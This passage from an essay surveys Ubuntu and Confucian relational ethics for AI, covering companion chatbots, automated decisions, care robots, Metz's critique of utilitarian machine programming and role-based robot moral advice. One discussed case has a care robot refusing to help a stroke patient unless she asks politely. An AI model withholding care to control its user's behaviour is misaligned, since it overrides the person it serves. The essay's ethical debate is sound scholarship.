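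Woodard, who defends the common good, thinks the opposing view leaves out people's collective failure towards someone whom nobody befriends. Companion chatbots could make such failures common. If an old man's neighbours all know that he talks to a chatbot every night, each has a reasonable excuse for not visiting. We might find nothing wrong under a theory that covers only whether each neighbour treated him with respect, even though he has no human company.

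### Automated decisions about people

In 2020 the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi brought the idea of relational personhood into AI policy. Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* argues that the harms of AI, and of automated decision-making in particular, are essentially violations of relational personhood. Western philosophers came to treat rationality as the mark of a person, and Mhlambi holds that the development of AI has depended on that view. If personhood lies in relationships instead, a system that reduces people to data points leaves out the relationships that make them persons.

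Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that Mhlambi judges conduct by three connected standards: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Predictive policing violates these standards because it examines individuals' data apart from their community, which strips people of dignity and weakens both them and the community. Mhlambi also criticises data colonialism, in which companies extract data from people, much as colonial powers extracted resources, and justify it as progress.

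It is not always clear whose personhood suffers. According to Wright, anyone who violates the three standards becomes "not a person" in the moral sense, though they can regain their personhood. By this reasoning, a police force that uses a biased algorithm loses its own personhood, while the people it watches lose privacy and dignity, which ordinary lists of AI harms already include. Gyekye's explanation of the Akan phrase fits this reading well, since "not a person" would then be a severe judgment on the police.

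The complaint that such systems separate people from their communities also needs qualifying. Chicago police once ranked residents by their risk of violence, partly using records of who had been arrested together. That system took relationships into account, but could have damaged them if young men avoided old friends to keep their scores down. This would be relational harm, and researchers could look for it by asking residents whether they had stopped seeing people.

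Some of Mhlambi's concerns don't depend on Ubuntu. Gädeke compares Ubuntu with republicanism, a political theory mainly about domination, or one party's unchecked power over another. A republican can object to mass surveillance because it gives companies and police this kind of power, without holding any view about how people become persons. Ubuntu describes what makes relationships good, so it matters most when a relationship gets worse without anyone dominating anyone, as with Themba and his mother.

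Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, bases her case for relational ethics partly on the limits of prediction. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) holds that nobody can predict complex human behaviour precisely, even in principle, because people and societies are open-ended and keep changing. Predictions can also make themselves come true. If a bank refuses an applicant because its model predicts default, the applicant never gets the chance to repay. Birhane therefore rejects the idea that bias is a deviation from a correct description of the world. A hiring model that ranks women low may accurately describe a firm that never promoted them. Birhane wants researchers to understand such patterns before predicting from them, and to begin with the people a system harms most.

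The argument that perfect prediction is impossible doesn't show that lending models are unjust, because a bank only needs a model to predict better than its other methods. The point about self-fulfilling predictions is more useful, because it could change how people test a model. An evaluator could approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would reject and see how many repay. Ordinary tests use past decisions, so they leave these applicants out.

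Birhane's strongest evidence comes from audits of ImageNet and Tiny Images, two large collections of images used to train AI. The audits found offensive categories and led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. This was a success, but the audits mostly exposed harm to the people in the pictures and the groups insulted by the labels. An ordinary concern with dignity and consent could have led to the same result. Birhane also draws on Black feminist thought and theories of embodied cognition, so Ubuntu is only one source of the relational view, which Birhane treats as a habit of thought more than a method.

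### Autonomy and its conditions

Most AI ethics guidelines include a principle of autonomy, usually meaning self-determination, informed consent or control over one's data. Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, argue that this reflects a mainly liberal, Western idea of autonomy as rational choice. They think it misses many ways AI can violate autonomy, especially harms that follow from colonisation and fall on people who are already marginalised. They propose a relational account that draws on moral philosophy and Ubuntu.

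Tiribelli argues in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* that oppression can shape both the options people have and how they judge them, so even a considered choice may reflect it. Tiribelli adds that people need social support, recognition or solidarity to act on their choices. Suppose the only lender in a town requires customers to hand over their phone contacts. A customer who reads the terms and agrees has made a rational choice that passes a test of informed consent. A relational test would also cover what happens to people who refuse and whether anyone helps them refuse.

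This changes what an evaluator would measure. It also creates a risk of paternalism, because somebody has to decide when oppression has distorted another person's judgment, and a community's leaders could use that power against members who disagree with them. The change doesn't depend on Ubuntu being true, because feminist philosophers had developed relational accounts of autonomy independently of Ubuntu, as Tiribelli acknowledges.

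Tiribelli also criticises fairness tests that only check whether a system performs equally well for everyone. One example is a program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It treated past medical spending as a sign of need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Tiribelli would use AI to investigate why such gaps arise and which relations of power maintain them. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who reported the problem in 2019, showed that predicting health as well as cost removed much of the bias. This better measure of individual need did not explain why hospitals had spent less on Black patients.

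### Machines in place of people

*Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022) applies relational personhood to robots that stand in for human company. It argues that people become fully human by showing qualities such as reciprocity and solidarity in their relationships with other people. Because nobody can experience equality, solidarity or reciprocity with a robot, treating robots as if they were human is morally worrying if it crowds out human relationships.

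The argument applies only if robots and chatbots crowd out human contact. It gives no reason to object to a robot that someone uses alongside friends, or to one that helps a shy person practise conversation. Philosophy cannot settle whether the crowding out happens, so it has to be tested in experiments.

Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, similarly argues that chatbots simulate conversation without sharing in human social life, so their users may get used to one-sided interaction without mutual recognition or shared vulnerability. Naidoo also warns of "relational apartheid", in which companies and public services leave poorer people to deal with machines while richer people still deal with humans.

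Evaluators rarely measure who gets to speak to a human being, or how quickly, but the warning about apartheid suggests that they should. A clinic's chatbot might give rich and poor patients equally accurate advice and pass every ordinary fairness test, even though only the rich patients ever reach a nurse. Evaluators should also compare the chatbot with what the clinic could offer without it, because some poorer patients would get no advice at all without it.

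Wright's summary suggests that a machine might count as a person if it served its community. Naidoo rejects attempts to treat AI as a bearer of Ubuntu, arguing that they misrepresent both what persons are and the tradition's social history. On this view, designers can build systems that support relationships between people, but a chatbot does not become a person by being very polite. Themba's mother would then be mistaken to think of the agent as another son, though she would be right to like it.

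### Against maximising utility

Metz's own argument about AI concerns how designers should program it. He rejects the utilitarian proposal to program machines to maximize the expected balance of good over bad, counting everyone equally. He grants that this looks rational and impartial, and that programmers like it because they can quantify it, but he raises four objections. He says he draws on African values because a long philosophical tradition probably contains some insight, not because the majority in each society decides what is right there.

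Metz's first objection to maximising concerns dignity. If a self-driving car has to hit either two pedestrians or one, it seems right for it to hit the one, which supports maximising. Metz then imagines that the car is carrying two badly injured passengers and can only get them to hospital in time to save their lives by running over a pedestrian. The choice is still between two lives and one, but now killing the one seems wrong. Metz explains the difference by the pedestrian's right to life, which rests on human dignity. Many sub-Saharan thinkers have traced dignity either to vital force, a divine energy present in everything, or to membership of a community, but Metz thinks the argument works whatever dignity's source.

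Metz's next objection concerns group rights. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives peoples, as well as individuals, rights such as freedom from domination. Metz imagines outside powers that enslave a small African people and force them to mine minerals for foreign economies. If enough foreigners benefited, a utilitarian weapons system could help the slaveholders. Metz thinks an automated weapon should help the people resist, however many foreigners benefit from their enslavement.

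The case is persuasive, but it does not isolate a group right, because enslaving people also violates each person's rights. A better test would be a foreign power that took over a small country peacefully, respected each resident's liberties and improved the hospitals, but abolished the country's parliament. If that is still wrong because of what it does to the people as a whole, the wrong involves self-government, which no resident could hold alone. Metz leaves open whether group rights reduce to individual rights, so the argument does not settle the dispute between individualists and their critics.

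Many African ethicists hold that people owe more to those with whom they have shared a life. Metz argues that in an emergency, a household robot should by default save the family's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier and would gain more from being saved. Similarly, a doctor who has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient should not let it leave that patient whenever another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs.

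The hospital example is less convincing than the household one. Patients who have never had a regular doctor, who are often the poorest, would do badly in a hospital where every robot favoured its own doctor's patients. Metz himself notes that it would be unjust for officials to use public resources to favour their families. Partial duties may be appropriate for a household machine but wrong for one that serves the public.

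The last objection is that utilitarianism forbids self-sacrifice when the person making it would lose more than others gained. If a hungry mother would benefit more from a meal than her hungry son, she would have to eat it herself. Metz thinks she may give it to him. In the same way, a parent should be free to set a care robot to save a sick child first in a fire, and an officer should be free to have a weapons system give his own life less weight than those of two other soldiers.

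Metz concedes that Kantians could accept the objections from dignity and self-sacrifice. He thinks the other two might count against Kantians as well as utilitarians. Kantians usually explain duties to particular people by promises or by benefits accepted from a shared scheme, which may not capture what someone owes their mother. Metz also sets aside rule-utilitarians, who judge general rules by their results and could defend a rule of looking after one's own family. Developers mostly train today's chatbots on examples and feedback rather than programming them to calculate everyone's welfare, so the objections apply to a design that few of these systems have.

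On Metz's view, a benchmark item that describes two people in a burning house and asks which one a robot should save has no correct answer until the tester says whose robot it is and how the people are related. To apply the objection from self-sacrifice, the tester would also need to know who chose the robot's settings. Scoring a reply without this information would favour the impartial answer.

### Trust between patients and clinicians

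*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) goes furthest in turning these ideas into instructions for developers. It treats trust as a relationship between people that AI affects, one that develops over time and requires something of both sides. European regulators and others instead treat trustworthiness as a property that a system has if it meets certain standards. The paper proposes four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and design publicity, which means explaining from the outset why developers designed a system as they did and what values it reflects.

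One of their two examples is a program that advises doctors on antibiotics. Before building it, the developers hold workshops where patients, clinicians and pharmacists agree on its aims, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without worse results for patients. Communities help decide which data the developers collect, and patients can limit later uses of their records without penalty. Doctors and patients then help design the program's explanations and agree on how to judge success. Once the program is in use, a dashboard shows how often it fails. If it recommends the wrong drug and a patient suffers, those responsible must admit the failure, investigate it and try to repair the relationship.

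Much of this is familiar from other work on involving users in design. The proposal for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, is more distinctive. An ordinary red team might lie about a patient's symptoms to get the program to recommend an antibiotic the patient doesn't need. Amugongo and colleagues would also have the team explore how the program affects relationships of care, for example whether someone could use its recommendations to coerce a patient. That would require a test with at least two people, since a model's reply to a single user could be correct and still give a doctor a way to silence a patient.

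*Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI in Africa, illustrates the same gap between accuracy and care. A program might correctly identify a patient's risk and recommend the best-supported treatment, but ignore family obligations or religious commitments that make the treatment impossible to follow. This is a good reason to study patients after they leave the clinic. But if they recover less often because the advice didn't fit their lives, a conventional study of health outcomes would also detect the problem.

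Amugongo and colleagues admit that they have no metrics for trust. They suggest useful measures for the antibiotic program, such as inappropriate prescriptions, delays and the number of alerts that tire doctors out, but a hospital could improve every one of them while patients trusted their doctors less. Their approach would also take time. Mhlambi accepts that drawback, saying in an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) published in part that a process that seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

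### Whether Ubuntu can guide anyone

Kinfe Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, doubts that any of this is usable guidance. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) objects that writers describe Ubuntu in terms such as solidarity, harmony and consensus, which are vague and not especially African. The saying about persons gives a developer no instructions for designing a product. People have also used the word for a worldview, a philosophy, a way of doing business and a theory of justice, and its meaning varies across southern Africa. Even *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, which takes an Ubuntu-inspired approach, calls the concept difficult and, according to some, impossible to define.

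*Beyond a buzzword* (2025), from the University of Cape Town, makes a similar complaint. It says that writers often describe a problem such as bias or data colonialism and present Ubuntu as the answer without showing how it changes the analysis. The complaint is fair to much of the literature. For example, the saying alone cannot settle how much privacy people should have. Mhlambi condemns surveillance because it destroys privacy and with it dignity, but some writers conclude just as easily from Ubuntu that members of a community should have few secrets from each other.

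Other ethical concepts are vague too, though. The word "fairness" is no clearer on its own, yet computer scientists have developed dozens of ways to measure it. Metz's principle is at least as definite as those in most AI guidelines, since it distinguishes between cases and provides reasons. Yilma discusses Metz's work mainly to ask which values count as African, and does not test whether the principle overcomes the objection that Ubuntu is vague.

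The definite versions of Ubuntu disagree, which is the greater difficulty. On Menkiti's view Themba is the victim, while on Gyekye's there may be no victim. On Metz's, the answer depends on what remains of the relationship between mother and son. An evaluator who wanted to use Ubuntu would have to choose one version and defend the choice, much as someone testing for fairness has to choose between rival definitions.

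Lawyers have also had trouble applying ubuntu. Several judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court appealed to it in 1995, when the court abolished the death penalty. But Kroeze (2020), in *Once More uBuntu*, argues that a recent attempt to give the concept enough content to solve legal problems largely fails, partly because some of the proposed rules are social or moral ones that no court could enforce. The enforcement problem matters less for AI testing, since a developer can adopt a standard that no court would impose.

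A more radical objection is that Ubuntu belongs to the past. In "The end of ubuntu" (2013), the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that it suited small, close communities that industry and modern life have largely displaced, and that political elites now promote it for their own purposes. Metz replied in "Just the beginning for ubuntu" (2014) that neither point shows the ethic to be false or useless in a modern society. He argued that elites can misuse any ideal, and that scholars had only recently begun to develop this one properly.

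Metz is right that an ethic can be sound even when few people live by it. Yilma cites attacks on African migrants in South Africa as evidence that Ubuntu has little influence there, but people who believe in Ubuntu could also use it to condemn the attacks. Matolino and Kwindingwi's point about social conditions is harder to dismiss for AI. If a city's residents have no shared practices, an evaluator cannot measure damage to those practices, and a test developed in a village may not work in the city.

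Yilma also doubts that Ubuntu can represent a continent of 55 countries, since even its supporters place it mainly in the south. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that treating Ubuntu as Africa's only contribution to ethics hides other African thinkers, including those who write about movement and encounters with outsiders. A test that used Ubuntu to represent every African user's values would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake its authors wanted to correct, which is treating one tradition's values as everyone's.

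### Ubuntu in official texts

Ubuntu has influenced a global agreement. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence includes the value of "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The Recommendation doesn't name Ubuntu, but according to Yilma, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who helped draft it, says the clause was meant to incorporate Ubuntu along with Buddhist and Taoist thought. Six of the 24 experts in the drafting group came from Africa. Combining the three traditions probably made the clause easier for states to accept, but it also removed anything on which the traditions differ.

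The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was more explicit in its Resolution 473, also from 2021. It calls on states to take African values seriously when they regulate AI, and lists Ubuntu, a communitarian ethos, and freedom from domination and discrimination. A footnote describes Ubuntu as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other". Yilma objects that the resolution lists a communitarian ethos separately from Ubuntu, which already is one, and that freedom from discrimination is a universal principle.

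Yilma then examined the five national AI strategies that African governments had published in English, together with continental texts.

| Strategy | Ethical content, as Yilma describes it | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2018 | Calls for a code of ethics but does not say who should write it | Absent |
| Egypt, 2019 | No ethical framework; a 2023 charter adds five principles common in Western guidelines | Absent |
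| Ghana, 2022 | Plans to review and circulate guidance from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO | Absent |
| Benin, 2023 | Lists key concepts, including people, the planet, peace and solidarity | Indirect |
| Rwanda, 2023 | Promises practical ethical guidelines | Absent |
| African Union, 2024 | Plans ethical guidelines that respect African values | Named |

Even the evidence for Benin is weak. Its list opens with "People, the planet, prosperity, peace", which are four of the five themes of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Most of the rest, including solidarity, closely matches the headings in a well-known 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. The list could easily have come from those two sources, though the drafters may also have had Ubuntu in mind.

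Yilma's conclusion that no other national or continental initiative refers to Ubuntu is too strong. The African Union's strategy, as Yilma reports, says that future guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". This wording is close to Menkiti's position and conflicts with Gyekye's, though the drafters may not have realized they were taking a side. Yilma finds "respect" ambiguous, since it could mean building AI around these values or merely preventing AI from damaging them. For a safety evaluation, the second meaning is easier to work with, because a tester could look for damage to a practice without first designing a machine that embodies it.

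The other strategies' omission of Ubuntu is weak evidence that it cannot guide AI policy. Digital affairs ministries led most of the drafting, and Yilma suggests that teams without ethicists paid little attention to ethics of any kind. The sample also includes only five strategies and leaves out those that Algeria and Senegal published in French. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, had already noted how little anyone had done to present a unified African position in global discussions of AI ethics.

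In April 2025, the African Commission published a draft study on AI and human rights. It describes Ubuntu as a framework of values such as interconnectedness and solidarity, and says that designers must first identify which values to build into AI systems. It leaves that work to African states and "African stakeholders". Yilma points out that the draft's wording seems to exclude AI companies based outside Africa, the companies that critics most often accuse of ignoring African values. Some researchers have begun to identify these values on a smaller scale, for example with UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for African languages.

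## Confucian ethics: roles, family and harmony

Writers on Ubuntu mostly ask how well people relate to one another, while Confucian writers first ask what roles people hold in each other's lives, because a daughter owes her father things that she doesn't owe a neighbour. Starting from roles makes it easier to identify exactly which practice a machine has displaced, but it also makes the idea of harm depend on family roles that many people consider unjust.

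In an invented case, Chen Lan lives across the city from her widowed father, who is 82. For years she came every evening to cook, help him wash and listen to him complain about the neighbours. Then she buys a robot that lifts him, cooks, hands him his medicine and chats with him in a copy of her voice. Mr Chen falls less often, eats better and says he is content. Lan starts coming once a month, and eventually only at New Year.

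### Humaneness, ritual and the five relationships

The central Confucian virtue is *ren*, which translators translate as humaneness, benevolence or goodness. People express it through *li*, or ritual propriety, which includes weddings, ancestral rites and everyday manners, such as how a son greets his father. *Ren* and *li* depend on each other, because a bow without respect is an empty gesture and other people can recognise respect only when it shows in conduct.

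Confucians emphasize five relationships: parent and child, ruler and minister, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Mencius, who developed Confucius's ideas in the fourth century BCE, thought that each had its own standard, such as affection between parent and child and faithfulness between friends. *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?* (Qiu and Cheng, 2025) stresses that the duties are mutual: a parent owes kindness just as a child owes filial piety (*xiao*), or respectful care for parents. Mencius also held that people who learn to care at home can extend that concern to strangers.

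People are in harmony (*he*) when they fulfil these relationships well, even if they disagree. In the *Zuo Commentary*, an early Chinese history, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup made by balancing different ingredients, and mere agreement to water flavoured with more water. He concludes that a good minister tells the ruler what is wrong with a plan. Governments have since appealed to harmony to silence critics, however.

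### Role ethics and virtue ethics

The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read Confucian thought as a role ethics. *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2021) quotes their definition of human beings as "the sum of the roles we live in consonance with our fellows". On this view, people do not first exist apart from their roles and then choose which to take up. Roles also carry expectations, so calling someone a daughter implies something about how she should treat her father.

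In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) contrast this role reading with the common reading of Confucianism as virtue ethics, concerned above all with good character. On the virtue reading, Lan's visits to her father let her develop and exercise humaneness, which she might still do elsewhere, for example as a nurse. On the role reading, nursing strangers cannot replace what she did as a daughter, because being his daughter is part of who she is.

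The philosopher Christine Swanton objects that a role can be bad, so virtues must be more basic than roles. The political theorist Daniel Bell adds that roles change over time and conflict with one another. He accepts that roles limit what people may do, but denies that they determine everything people ought to do. Peimin Ni replies that Ames and Rosemont never meant roles to supply ready-made rules, and that people work out what a role requires as they live it with particular others. Ni's reply explains how roles can be flexible but not how anyone could tell that a family had worked its roles out badly, so some standard from outside the role still seems necessary.

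### How a role can be harmed

Role ethicists and virtue ethicists agree that people become good through practice. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) gives the example of a father who learns to be a good father by dealing with his daughter, which no book could teach him. Anyone who does not practise rituals thoughtfully therefore misses chances for moral growth. Ames defines moral conduct as behaviour that helps people grow in the roles they live together, and immoral conduct as the opposite. If this is right, a machine that takes away the practice of a role also takes away a means of becoming a better person, even if everyone is comfortable.

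A role can be emptied when someone keeps the title but a machine or another person does the things that made up the role. Lan is still Mr Chen's daughter, but the robot now does nearly everything she used to do in that role. A role can also be corrupted when people still perform it but learn to perform it badly. Suppose the robot sent Lan a daily score for her father's mood, and she began to visit only when the score fell. She would still be looking after him, but more like a technician responding to a fault than a daughter.

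A role is no longer practised when too few people perform it for the young to learn it by watching. If most families in the city bought such robots, children might grow up without ever seeing an adult care for a parent. That would be a collective harm, whereas the harm between Lan and her father is relational.

The idea also applies outside the family. In *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life*, Sta. Maria (2025) examines the online game *League of Legends*, which ranks players individually but has them compete in teams that change from match to match. Players therefore tend to treat teammates as temporary means to a higher rank, and some abuse them. The game has corrupted the role of teammate, and a reviewer who read only the chat messages would miss the ranking system that encourages the insults.

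The claim of harm can hold even though Mr Chen is content, because the main loss may be Lan's. Similarly, on Menkiti's version of Ubuntu, the victim is Themba, not the mother he no longer phones. Metz would instead ask whether father and daughter still share a life and care about each other, whatever their roles. The Confucian account is more exact about which acts matter, so an observer could look for them, but it depends more on the role being a good one.

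### The case for care robots

Some Chinese scholars think robots can help children be filial. *Realization and Limitation of Filial Piety by Robot Nursing* (2023) divides robot nursing into shallow, deep and good care, which it matches to supporting, respecting and obeying parents. It concludes that robots can in theory help with filial piety. Sun and Li (2025), in *The Realization and Limitations of "Filial Piety Ethics" in Robotic Caregiving*, use almost the same scheme but replace obeying parents with pleasing them.

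The match is convincing for support, since a meal nourishes Mr Chen whether Lan or a robot cooks it, but weaker for respect. Confucius remarked that people feed their dogs and horses too, so feeding a parent without reverence is hardly filial. A robot can speak to Mr Chen respectfully, but that doesn't mean Lan respects him.

A better defence is that robots give families time. *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (Bell, 2026) starts from China's political culture, which is officially Marxist but increasingly draws on Confucian tradition for legitimacy. Bell finds that Confucians and Communists both want to free people from material necessity but differ on what people should do with that freedom. For Confucians, a good life consists of humane and harmonious relationships that begin in the family, while Communists, following Marx, value creative work.

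Bell argues that Confucians should welcome self-driving cars because families can talk during the journey, and that Communists should welcome them because passengers can write or paint. Confucians should also welcome care robots if they let elderly people spend more time with those they love, and Communists should do so if the robots help elderly people do something creative, such as cook an excellent meal. Bell is less keen on AI teachers, because Confucians value a teacher who knows the student, sets an example and perhaps sings with the class after lessons. He considers an AI teacher a second choice for places where no human teacher is available.

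These standards can conflict. A robot that helps Mr Chen cook elaborate dinners by himself satisfies the Communist standard, but Lan used to visit partly to cook for him. The essay does not settle which standard should take priority. Bell's conditions are still useful because they concern what people do with the time a robot saves. An evaluator could ask Lan to keep a diary for a month before the robot arrives and again six months later, to see whether she spends her free evenings with her father or working late.

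Bell also suggests making care robots ugly, so that old people are less likely to imagine an emotional bond with them. But a frail person might find such a robot frightening and refuse its help. In the Chens' case, the father's attachment to the robot also matters less than his daughter's absence, which making the robot ugly would not prevent.

### Sincerity and self-deception

Qiu and Cheng are more hostile. They were replying to the philosopher Fang Xudong, who defended companion and sex robots in 2024 by arguing that they could embody the "wifely virtue" of obedience without oppressing any woman. Their main objection is that such robots undermine sincerity (*cheng*), the agreement between what people feel and how they act. A person who falls in love with a robot has to treat it as someone who loves them back while knowing it is a machine. Qiu and Cheng regard this as self-deception that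 gradually makes people less sensitive to other human beings.

The argument does not establish that pretence involves self-deception. People cry at films without believing the characters are real, and Mr Chen may enjoy the robot's conversation in the same way. Experiments are needed to determine whether artificial company makes people worse at human company, and researchers have begun to run them on companion chatbots. Qiu and Cheng also object that a robot cannot bear children and so breaks the chain of generations, but this would count equally against childless human couples.

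Qiu and Cheng's argument about elder care is stronger because it concerns the child. A robot that keeps a parent company also relieves the children's guilt about being away. If the children then visit less, Qiu and Cheng think, they deceive themselves about how well they are looking after their parents. Qiu and Cheng accept a robot that lifts an elderly parent but reject one that simulates filial conversation to excuse the child from visiting. They estimate that robots could cut a household's weekly housework from 48 hours to 33, but the family must consciously put the 15 hours saved back into its relationships.

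That last demand is severe. Lan may have been exhausted, and a daughter who sleeps for some of those hours isn't obviously doing wrong. Rest might also make her kinder when she visits. A more reasonable requirement is that she spend some of the time on the relationship.

*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* also warns that care robots may weaken relatives' sense of responsibility for looking after the old. *Confucian Philosophy Revitalized in the Digital Era* (2026) warns that chatbots and social media may make family relationships superficial. Both predictions are plausible, but researchers would have to follow families over time to test them, since families that had already drifted apart might be more likely to use robots.

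### When a robot protects the relationship

Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* starts from the fact that old people can behave badly. One example comes from focus groups run by Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, which discussed Nina, a fictional 70-year-old woman recovering from a stroke. Nina shouts at her daughter, who now dreads visiting. Nina's robot refuses to help her unless she asks politely. Many participants, especially older ones, thought that a mere robot should not try to control her.

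Draper and Sorell defended the robot because politeness would help Nina return to ordinary social life. Elder notes that this reasoning gives little guidance about a hospice patient, who will not return to that life. In Elder's view, Nina's rudeness matters because it damages her relationship with her daughter, which is valuable however long Nina has to live.

Elder draws on the scholar Yong Huang to show that early Confucians did not think filial piety required the daughter to put up with it. The philosopher Xunzi told children to disobey when obedience would endanger their parents, disgrace them or lead to an uncivilised life. Children also have a duty to remonstrate, which means telling a parent gently and respectfully that they are wrong. The legendary king Shun, whose parents were abusive, married without asking them because he knew his father would refuse. Mencius explained that giving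 up marriage would have made Shun bitter towards his parents, so disobeying them protected his ability to care for them.

A robot can give an exhausted daughter some respite, or object to an insult so that she doesn't have to. It can also remind a father to take his pills and send the record to his doctor, which spares the family a daily quarrel. Elder opposes using robots as a substitute for personal care unless relatives or carers need protection from harm. Without this exception, filial piety could trap a child with a violent parent.

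Elder also approves of a system that engineers built with the daughter of a man with dementia. When he approached the front door at night, it played a recording of her voice encouraging him to go back to bed. Lan's robot also uses her voice, yet Qiu and Cheng would condemn it. The man's daughter lent her voice to care she was still giving, whereas Lan's robot stands in for visits she no longer makes. An evaluator who examined only the two machines could find them equally safe, honest and kind. To tell them apart, the evaluator would have to include both parent and child in the analysis and know something about what the child did before the machine was introduced.

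### Rites for robots, and reminders for people

Confucian writers have also asked what robots themselves should do. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler propose giving robots role obligations, or "rites", instead of rights. Seok (2024) reports in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* that they think rights set people and machines against each other, whereas roles encourage teamwork. If Lan's nephew kicked the care robot for fun, the family could blame him for failing in his duties to a household that depends on the robot, without claiming that it had a right not to be kicked.

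The proposal works best among people who already cooperate. Rights are most useful when cooperation fails, and a mistreated member of a human family may need them. A robot without interests loses nothing by lacking rights, but if robots ever came to have interests, the proposal would leave them with duties and little protection.

Seok considers a more basic objection. Confucius said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a tool with one limited use, and a programmed machine seems very much like a vessel. Seok still thinks an AI system could learn the duties of particular roles through interaction, even if it cannot achieve perfect virtue.

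*Confucian Robot Ethics*, by Zhu and colleagues, sets out the rules JeeLoo Liu has developed from this idea. A robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. It must not cause people the greatest displeasure when it has other options. It must also help people to improve morally, unless that would conflict with either of the other duties. If the Chens' robot is assigned to meet all of Mr Chen's needs, it can fulfil its role perfectly while leaving Lan little to do for her father. Its duty to help her become a better daughter would yield to that role. A designer could avoid this by defining the role as, for example, helping the family to care for him.

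The relationships researchers have designed for robots have a similar gap. Zhu and colleagues suggest replacing the five traditional Confucian relationships with pairs such as owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. Because the robot is always one member of the pair, none of these describes what it owes to a relationship between two other people, which is the kind of relationship that robots in elder care can harm.

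A robot could still remind people of their own roles. Lan's robot might ask her whether a good daughter would wait until New Year. Zhu, Williams and their colleagues have tested reminders of this kind, with mixed results. In an early study that Zhu and colleagues describe, a robot instructor refused a request to help with cheating. It asked either whether that would be cheating or whether a good instructor would do it. Participants thought the robot fulfilled its role better when it mentioned the role, but the researchers found no sign that participants reflected more on their own conduct.

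In *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) gave people a dice game in which they could cheat to increase their pay. Before playing, participants watched a video of a robot or a human. Some heard that cheating is wrong, some that it would make them a cheater, and some that a good member of their online work community would not do it. Others heard no advice. The appeal to their role as community members reduced cheating when a human made it, but none of the robot's advice did.

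In a later laboratory experiment, however, students donated more lottery tickets to a university charity event after a robot gave them role-based advice than after it appealed to a moral rule. *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, by Wen, Kim and colleagues, reports four experiments with 316 participants in total. The results suggest that role-based language may work better when people also have a chance to reflect on ethical principles, and that practice afterwards may help them grow into the role.

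These studies are only a weak test of Confucian ethics, because belonging to an online marketplace for small tasks is a minor role compared with being someone's daughter, and a dice game lasts minutes. A stronger test would give reminders to a randomly chosen half of families with care robots, compare visits over a year, and ask the parents what the visits were like. Even if the reminders worked, Confucians would want to know whether Lan visited out of affection or only to stop the reminders.

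### Privacy between roles

A care robot also learns a lot about a household. Liberal writers usually treat privacy as an individual's claim, valuable in itself and because people need it to develop autonomy. Zhu and colleagues, drawing on the information ethicist Charles Ess, report that individual privacy has mainly had bad associations in Confucian thought, such as hiding a shameful secret from the community. This view alone would do little to protect Mr Chen's privacy.

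Roles can also give people reasons to keep quiet. In a passage of the *Analects* that Elder discusses, someone boasts of a local man who reported his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his village fathers and sons do not disclose each other's wrongdoing. Huang thinks this silence preserves the trust a son needs to correct his father. On either account, privacy protects a relationship as well as a person.

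If the self is defined by its roles, who should receive a piece of information depends on their relationship to the person it concerns. The robot may tell Lan about a fall and the doctor about missed pills, but not Lan's employer about either. Mr Chen's consent would not be enough to let the manufacturer sell recordings of family arguments, because the recordings also reveal things about Lan. The American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum reaches similar rules without Confucianism, by asking whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting.

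The accounts give different answers when Mr Chen starts drinking and wants to hide it from his daughter, Lan. A liberal would usually let him decide, as long as he is competent. On the role-based view, Lan's duty to remonstrate gives her some claim to know. An evaluator could test the robot by asking it for the same fact while posing as a daughter, a doctor and a stranger, and checking whether its answers differ appropriately. But people disagree about what counts as appropriate, and a wrong disclosure can be dangerous. A gay teenager, for example, may most need to keep secrets from parents, whose role gives them the strongest claim to know. Role-based privacy is therefore safer as an addition to individual privacy than as a replacement.

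### Hierarchy and the feminist reply

The teenager's case illustrates a general objection. Most of the five relationships place one person above another, and the traditional list includes father and son but not mother and daughter. Kathleen Higgins worries that role ethics rests on an idealised picture of the family and could reinforce oppressive roles, especially for sexual minorities and anyone who fills a role in an unusual way. Fang's obedient robot wife shows how easily a modern writer can treat subordination as the essence of a role.

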